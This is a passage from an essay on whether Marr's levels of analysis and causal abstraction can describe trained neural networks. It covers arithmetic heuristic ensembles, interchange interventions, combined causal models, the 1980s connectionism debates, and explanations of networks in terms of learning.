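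The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true. Suppose that the only accurate account of a model's arithmetic is a list of thousands of rules about ranges, remainders and last digits. The list may not deserve the name "algorithm", but it still describes what the model represents and how it gets from the operands to the answer. Keller and Eisenmann place the analysis of single neurons at Marr's implementational level. That level fits a statement about which neuron fires, but not the statement that the model favors answers ending in 8 when the operands end in 6 and 8, because another network could follow the same rule with different neurons.

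### Processes that are their own simplest description

Marr considered a similar possibility in his 1977 essay "Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View", which distinguishes two types of theory. A Type 1 theory sets out what a system computes and why, separately from the algorithms that might carry it out. This became the computational level of *Vision*. But Marr saw no reason why every problem should have a Type 1 theory. Some might be solved by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description", and a Type 2 theory describes how they do so.

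Marr's example was protein folding. Many forces act on the chain as it moves, but at any moment only a few determine what happens next. There may be no way to predict the final shape without following the interactions. Marr preferred Type 1 theories where they exist, and he warned that failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

Arithmetic in a language model fits this distinction only in part. Addition already has a Type 1 theory, since Marr's example of shoppers at a cash register explains what the register computes and why, and that theory holds however GPT-J works internally. But the way the model adds might resemble protein folding. If so, the idea of a Type 2 theory applies one level lower than Marr intended, to a system that solves a well-understood problem by a process with no short description.

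A Type 2 theory is still a theory, because it simplifies what it explains. A chemist who explains protein folding by the forces along the chain leaves out a great deal about the atoms. An account of a heuristic ensemble can likewise leave out most of the weights and keep the rules, their strengths and how their outputs combine. The account may not apply well to other networks, which could have learned different rules.

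### Testing an ensemble as a causal model

A heuristic ensemble is also a causal model. Each rule can be a variable whose value is how strongly the rule applies, and the output is the sum of the rules' votes. Researchers can therefore test the ensemble with interchange interventions, like any other proposed algorithm, and compare it with the alternatives.

Consider 226 − 68 as the base and 329 − 13 as the source. Someone who subtracts in columns gets 8 from the last digits of the base and has to borrow from the tens. In the source, the last digits give 6 and there is nothing to borrow. An experimenter now replaces everything that the network has computed from the base's last digits with its values from the source:

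| Procedure | What the base still supplies | What the source supplies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction in columns | 22 − 6 = 16 in the tens | last digit 6, no borrowing | 166 |
| Voting by rules | a result from 150 to 160 | last digit 6 | 156 |

Both procedures give 158 in an ordinary run, but the swap distinguishes them.

The proposed rules belong to individual neurons, so an experimenter could group those neurons directly, without searching for a rotation. This makes a spurious match less likely. A search for directions would need more care, because it could pick out parasite features like those Sutter, Yao and colleagues found for addition.

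Researchers could not test every combination of thousands of neurons, so they would have to merge the neurons into a few variables, such as rough size and last digit, and check whether the merged model still predicts the results of the swaps. If it did, they would have found a compact algorithm within the ensemble.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

A model might also use one procedure for some inputs and another for the rest. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) offered an early way to look for this in networks that judge whether one sentence implies another. The method takes 1,000 examples and links any two for which swaps in both directions match the proposed algorithm. It then looks for the largest set in which every example is linked to every other. The algorithm describes the network perfectly on that set, but a single failed swap leaves two examples unlinked.

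Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a more flexible version. They trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and it solved all 1,000 possible problems. They then looked for variables that might appear on the way to the answer: each number on its own, the sum of each pair, and the total.

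Up to layer 4, the researchers could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, each partial sum correctly predicted the results of some swaps but not others. The sum of the first two numbers predicted them better than the sums of other pairs, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and can't use the third while processing the second. The model seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs in these layers.

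A combined causal model describes this by dividing the inputs into groups and giving each group its own algorithm. In one of Pîslar and colleagues' illustrations, the model adds the first two numbers first if x is at most 3, adds the last two first if x is 4, 5 or 6, and adds all three at once if x is larger. For an input (x, y, z), the intermediate variable is

x + y if x ≤ 3,

y + z if 3 < x ≤ 6,

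x + y + z if x > 6.

For example, take (2, 5, 4) as the base and (3, 1, 9) as the source. Both are in the first group, so the base's partial sum of 7 becomes the source's 4, and the answer changes from 11 to 8.

An algorithm whose only variable is the total fits every input trivially, like the answer-only model of the pairs puzzle. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure a combined model in two ways. Its faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy, and its strength is

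1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm ÷ all inputs).

A greedy search assigns as many inputs as it can to the informative algorithms while keeping their accuracy above a chosen threshold.

Combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the accuracy threshold was high. The clearest figures come from a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with two variables and 64 possible inputs. When perfect accuracy was required, single algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs, whereas one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the threshold was 0.8, single and combined models all covered every input.

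Some of this gain comes from the method itself. A single algorithm is a special case of a combination, so the best combination can't do worse than the best single algorithm. The search also chooses the groups by looking at which swaps succeed, and it scores each algorithm only on swaps between inputs in the same group. Groups that followed a simple rule, such as the size of x, would be good evidence that the model switches procedures, but groups that can be specified only by listing their members would be much weaker evidence. At the extreme, a combined model could give every input its own group and become a table of answers.

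### Length, accuracy and new inputs

Heuristic ensembles and combined models can both fit a network more closely by becoming longer, so a fair comparison has to report each description's length as well as its accuracy. The length should include the rules, the alignment map, any rule for dividing the inputs into groups, and any exceptions.

We could try this on Kantamneni and Tegmark's models. On the 10,000 sums, Llama3.1-8B was right 98.0% of the time and GPT-J 80.5%. We could describe either model's answers as correct addition with a list of exceptions, but the list would have 200 entries for Llama and 1,950 for GPT-J. A heuristic account of GPT-J would justify its extra length if it predicted most of those mistakes. We can apply the same method to a model's internal workings by counting the swaps that each description gets wrong.

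Researchers could also add rules to a description one at a time, starting with the most useful, and plot its accuracy against its length. If a few rules about size and remainders predicted the results of nearly all the swaps, the model would have a compact algorithm with some untidy details. If accuracy kept rising slowly over thousands of rules, the ensemble would be close to its own simplest description, as in a Type 2 theory.

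Unfamiliar inputs can also help show whether a model uses a general procedure or a collection of narrow rules. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 420, whereas adding on circles and a line should work across the whole range. One way to test this would be to train a model on sums while leaving out every sum with a result from 400 to 450. A general procedure should still handle the missing sums, but a model that relied on narrow rules should do badly in the middle of the gap, where neighboring rules don't reach. Testing a model on larger numbers would not be as clean, because above a certain size it splits each number into several tokens and has to process them differently.

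The networks that learned modular addition answered correctly on pairs of numbers they had never seen. This was a weaker test than testing them across a gap in the training data would have been, because the unseen pairs were scattered among the training pairs.

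## Objections that the three levels do not fit distributed, learned systems

Marr explained his levels with a cash register, whose engineers gave every digit its own place and chose each step in advance. Nobody designed a trained network this way, and heuristic ensembles are one sign of the difference. In the 1980s, when networks first became popular as models of the mind, psychologists and philosophers raised broader objections: that a network spreads its information over many units, that three levels are too few, and that nobody can study the levels separately. A more recent objection is that the best explanation of a trained network explains how it learned.

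### Memories without a location

Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units. In 1985 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a connectionist model of memory in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. One rival, John Morton's 1969 logogen model, gives every word its own detector, called a logogen, which fires when it has collected enough evidence that the word is present.

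The psychologist Donald Broadbent responded to the new model in *A question of levels* (1985). According to Rumelhart and McClelland's reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), he conceded that memory is probably distributed but considered this a matter of implementation. In his view, psychology belongs at Marr's computational level, so psychological evidence can't count for or against distributed storage. He added that distributed storage adds no computing power, because a system that stores each item in its own place can carry out the same computations.

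Rumelhart and McClelland answered that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level. Psychologists ask which problems are hard, how long they take to solve, and how performance declines under noise, and none of this matters at the computational level. The logogen model is an algorithmic-level theory, so it competes with their distributed model. The two would compete even if they had equal computing power, since two sorting procedures can produce the same lists in very different times. Even if both models fit the same experiment, they may be rival accounts that happen to agree on it, and neither has to implement the other.

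They disagree, for example, about repeated words. People recognize a word more easily if they met it recently, but the benefit is smaller if they read it the first time and hear it the second. To explain this, the logogen model needs separate detectors, called logogens, for written and spoken words, and perhaps for different written formats. Rumelhart and McClelland asked whether a word then has one logogen, three, or two and a half.

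A distributed model doesn't have to specify the number. Suppose a printed word activates ten units, the same word in handwriting activates seven of those ten, and the spoken word activates three. If reading the printed word strengthens the connections among its ten units, it will later help with the handwritten word more than with the spoken one. For any other change in presentation, the benefit will fall somewhere between none and full. The assumption that memories are distributed therefore affects behavior, which is hard to reconcile with Broadbent's claim that psychological evidence is irrelevant to it.

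Rumelhart and McClelland still thought that Broadbent was partly right, because their model describes memory in finer detail than logogens do. Many of their colleagues compared the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a high-level programming language, and the distributed model to the assembly code that a compiler produces from it. On that view, psychologists may as well keep using the higher-level model. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that a Pascal program and assembly code match exactly only when a compiler has produced one from the other. Someone who writes in assembly code can write many programs that no Pascal program would compile into, and no compiler produced the brain from a set of logogens. They preferred a comparison with physics, in which Newton's mechanics approximates quantum theory and physicists know where the approximation fails.

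### Symbols as an approximation

Paul Smolensky made the comparison with physics and developed it into a thesis about the mind in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He distinguished a conceptual level, whose elements stand for things people can name, from a subconceptual level of individual units. He expected a conceptual-level description to be reasonably precise when a novice consciously follows memorized rules. But he held that no conceptual-level description of intuition, in which he included perception, fluent speech and most skilled performance, is complete, formal and precise. He rejected the view that successful networks merely implement symbolic programs, and wrote that it would be a genuine defeat for connectionism if it proved correct.

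His main example is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if someone increases a resistor. Some of its units represent whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same. Others, called knowledge atoms, each represent a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. Under Ohm's law, for example, voltage equals current times resistance. The changes in these three quantities can combine in 27 ways, and the law allows 13 of them. It rules out a lower voltage when current and resistance both rise. The law is spread over the atoms for the allowed combinations, and no single unit contains it.

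The network's units update hundreds of times, with less and less randomness, until they settle on an answer. Smolensky used a quantity called harmony to measure how well a state fits the facts in the question and the constraints in the connections. Groups of units settle on parts of the answer in about the same order as a program would derive them one rule at a time.

Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always reaches the right answer, as if it had Ohm's law written inside it. If time is short, it may stop at a wrong answer. If the question contains contradictory facts, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can, whereas a strictly logical program could derive anything from a contradiction. Smolensky concluded that the network only appears to follow hard laws, and only under the right conditions.

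Causal abstraction offers a reply to the argument from distribution because it doesn't require a variable to have its own unit. For example, a rotation recovered the circuit's variables from the network trained on the pairs puzzle. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Smolensky himself had explained in 1986 how networks could realize concepts as linear structures, the assumption behind most searches of this kind today. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* reports similar success with two types of recurrent network. The networks' number variables resembled a program's, but were graded instead of sharply distinct.

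Translation hasn't always worked. Rotations failed to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, and no linear map can separate the symbols in the "onion" representations. Most of the successes also come from narrow tasks. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables*, which McClelland co-wrote, notes that networks tend to conform to simple algorithms in settings much simpler than real experience. It recommends using such algorithms to understand and control networks without accepting them as complete accounts.

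These results answer Broadbent better than they answer Smolensky. Smolensky allowed that networks have symbol-like structure but denied that a description in terms of symbols can be both complete and exact. Causal abstraction can represent part of what he had in mind, because an alignment map need not cover all of a network's states. For the circuit network, we could limit the map to well-posed questions and to states in which the units have settled. Ohm's law would then give the right answer every time, and the limit on the map would mark the boundary of what Smolensky called the Newtonian domain. The law would not predict what the network does with contradictory facts, so we would still need the units and their connections for that.

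### More than three levels

In his 1987 book *Consciousness*, the philosopher William Lycan used the name "two-levelism" for the view that the mind is explained at just two levels, the cognitive and the neural. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, accuses Marr of two-levelism and argues that his computational level doesn't answer the charge. A brain has systems made of areas, areas made of networks, and networks made of neurons. A computer's processor is similarly made of parts within parts, down to logic gates. At any of these levels, one can ask what a part does and how its own parts make that possible.

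Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski also emphasized many levels in *The Computational Brain*. The post agrees with them that there are many levels, but not that every level of the brain has both a computational and an algorithmic description. It accepts that claim for computers, where one can ask at each level what a component computes, what algorithm it uses, and how its parts implement that algorithm.

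If this is right, what counts as implementation depends on the task one starts with. In the circuit for the pairs puzzle, B₁ = [A₁ = A₂] is a single step, but checking whether two values are equal is also a task that different algorithms can perform. A chip could check whether both inputs are 1 or both are 0, while the hand-built network subtracts each input from the other and tests whether U₁ and U₂ are equal. These details are implementation to someone explaining how the circuit solves the puzzle, but to the engineer who designs the gate, they are the algorithm and the transistors are the implementation.

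Readers of the post disagreed about how much this weakens Marr's framework. Corey Maley commented that Marr's three levels might fit one routine in a computer, but not a whole system of any real complexity. Basileios Kroustallis defended Marr, who had distinguished lower and higher stages within the brain. Kroustallis read Marr as saying that an account of the computation is essential however much we learn about the physiology. This defense works if the levels are three kinds of question, because we can then ask all three about a brain area, a network or a single neuron.

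Causal abstraction allows any number of levels, because it defines a relation between two models, and such relations can be chained without limit. A chain might run from a chip through matrix multiplications to a learned algorithm and then to coarser descriptions of that algorithm. Rumelhart and McClelland had already suggested that the algorithmic level might contain many sublevels. Allowing more levels means giving up Marr's count of three. In a long chain, "the algorithmic level" could refer to several descriptions, so anyone who says that a network implements something has to specify both the detailed model and the simpler one. This requirement is useful because it makes claims about trained networks more precise.

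The levels in such a chain need not match the nested parts that the blog post describes. A group of neurons is a part of a network, as an area is a part of a brain, but a rotated direction mixes many neurons, each of which also contributes to other directions. Causal abstraction can therefore supply many levels even when no physical parts of the network correspond to them.

### Constraints between levels

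Marr recommended analyzing the task before looking for an algorithm. Critics doubt that anyone can complete this analysis without knowing the hardware. According to the blog post, not every procedure runs on every machine, so finding an algorithm's intermediate steps requires knowing what the components are and how they fit together. For example, Rumelhart and McClelland considered an algorithm for the brain less plausible if it has to store more separate events than there are synapses, the connections between nerve cells, or if it needs more than about one successive step per millisecond.

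Vilas and colleagues argue that the constraints extend to the computational level. A researcher can propose that a particular transformer computes a function that no transformer can compute, and the two levels of that explanation would then contradict each other. To avoid this, they suggest considering the architecture, the training method and even the initial weights when choosing the function.

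In their view, findings at higher levels also help with the lower ones. Neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech circuits are, but they understood what each part does only after proposing steps that speech processing might require. One such step is segmentation, which divides a continuous stream of sound into units. This idea about the algorithm changed which facts about the hardware researchers looked at. To understand how the brain carries out segmentation, they found it useful to set aside the detailed wiring and study rhythms in the activity of large groups of neurons.

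For example, a recurrent network can keep a running count by carrying its state forward and adding one for each new item. In a transformer, each update to a running count would need a later layer than the previous update, so counting 20 items this way would take about 20 layers. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables* shows that transformers with too few layers must solve its number tasks without this kind of running state. Such a model can instead recompute the number from the earlier items at each step. A researcher who knew only the task might spend a long time searching a shallow transformer for a running count.

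Vilas and colleagues also describe neuroscientists' attempts to work in only one direction between the levels. Some hoped that a sufficiently detailed map of the brain's connections would reveal how it produces thought, but critics say these projects delivered less than they promised. Vilas and colleagues think that advocates of working strictly from the task downward have also overstated their case. They recommend working at several levels at once and revising each whenever another changes.

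Much of this objection is compatible with Marr's account, since he called the levels loosely coupled and thought that brains suit parallel algorithms. But it does count against a strict order of work that starts with the function and ends with the hardware. Interpretability researchers haven't followed that order. Distributed alignment search starts from a proposed algorithm, whereas Nanda and colleagues started from the weights and activations of a network trained to add.

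The objection doesn't show that the levels are the same. A shallow transformer and a recurrent network need different algorithms for counting, but the correct count and the reason for computing it are the same for both. Causal abstraction itself links the levels, because a network and the permitted maps together determine which algorithms describe the network.

### Explaining a network by how it learned

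Lillicrap and Kording object to describing a trained network at all, because its weights may have no short description, whereas the code that defines it is short. They conjecture that the same is true of the brain, and that neuroscientists would do better to study the rules of learning and development than the properties those rules produce. On this view, the best explanation of a trained network would be its architecture, objective and learning rule.

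This explanation is short partly because it leaves out the training data. The code for an image-recognition network doesn't include a description of what a dog looks like; the network learns this from a large collection of images. The explanation also covers every network trained in the same way, so it can't account for differences between them. Two networks trained on modular addition from different random weights can end up with different frequencies. If we damage one of them, we might be able to use its frequencies to predict which sums it will now get wrong, but we can't predict this from the training code alone. Running the code again from the same starting weights would only produce another copy of the network to explain.

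Lillicrap and Kording's argument is stronger when the question is how a network will change. Smolensky discusses Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network, which was trained to turn English verbs into the past tense. Young children often say "went" correctly, then for a time say "goed" or "wented". In Smolensky's account, the connections that produce "went" also store all the other verbs. They work while the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular. As the child learns many regular verbs, strong connections that favor "-ed" overwhelm them, and restoring "went" takes a lot more practice. Even with an accurate description of how the early network produces "went", one could not have predicted this without knowing the learning rule and the verbs that came next.

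A smaller example shows why causal abstraction can't fill this gap. Consider two networks that each multiply an input by one weight to get a hidden value, then multiply that value by a second weight to get the output. The weights are 1 and 1 in network A, and 2 and 0.5 in network B, so both networks output the number they receive. If we map B's hidden value to A's by halving it, the two also agree under every intervention on that value, so they implement the same algorithm.

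Suppose we train both networks to output 2 when the input is 1, with loss ½(output − 2)² and step size 0.1. The gradient for each weight is then minus the other weight, so each weight rises by a tenth of the other.

| Network | Weights before | Output before | Weights after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.21 |
| B | 2, 0.5 | 1 | 2.05, 0.7 | 1.435 |

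B's output has moved about twice as far as A's. Rescaling the hidden value left the algorithm unchanged but changed how the network learns. In a linear network with more hidden units, rotating the hidden values would not change learning under ordinary gradient descent, which takes the same steps in rotated coordinates. It could change learning under Adam, which adjusts each weight's step size separately. Whether two networks with the same algorithm go on to learn the same way can therefore depend on the training method as well as on the map between them.

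Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that researchers often want to predict what a system will do after further learning, and that their own definition of implementation is not enough for this. An explanation of how a system adapts generally has to include its learning method, at least implicitly.

Researchers can also repeat their tests at different points in training. Nanda and colleagues did this for modular addition, Nikankin and colleagues for arithmetic heuristics, and Sutter and colleagues for a task about names. In the last study, the linear map fitted better as training went on, but the most flexible map fitted from the start. An account of how an algorithm develops during training therefore depends on the choice of map as much as the result of a single test does.

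This kind of history shows when a procedure appeared, but explaining why requires facts about training. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with a penalty on large weights, which gave the circular procedure an advantage over memorized answers. Without that penalty, a network with the same architecture, trained on the same data, could have kept its memorized answers.

In 2012 Tomaso Poggio, Marr's former collaborator, proposed adding levels for how a system learns and how evolution produced that ability. Vilas and colleagues think these levels will be difficult to apply to artificial networks, because the goals of biological learning and evolution have no straightforward equivalents there. But much of what Lillicrap and Kording want to include already has a place among Marr's three levels. The objective, together with the data, helps explain why a network computes the function it does,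 which is a computational-level question. The architecture limits which algorithms the network can run and belongs with the implementation. Only the learning rule has no place in Marr's scheme, and it made networks A and B respond differently to the same example.
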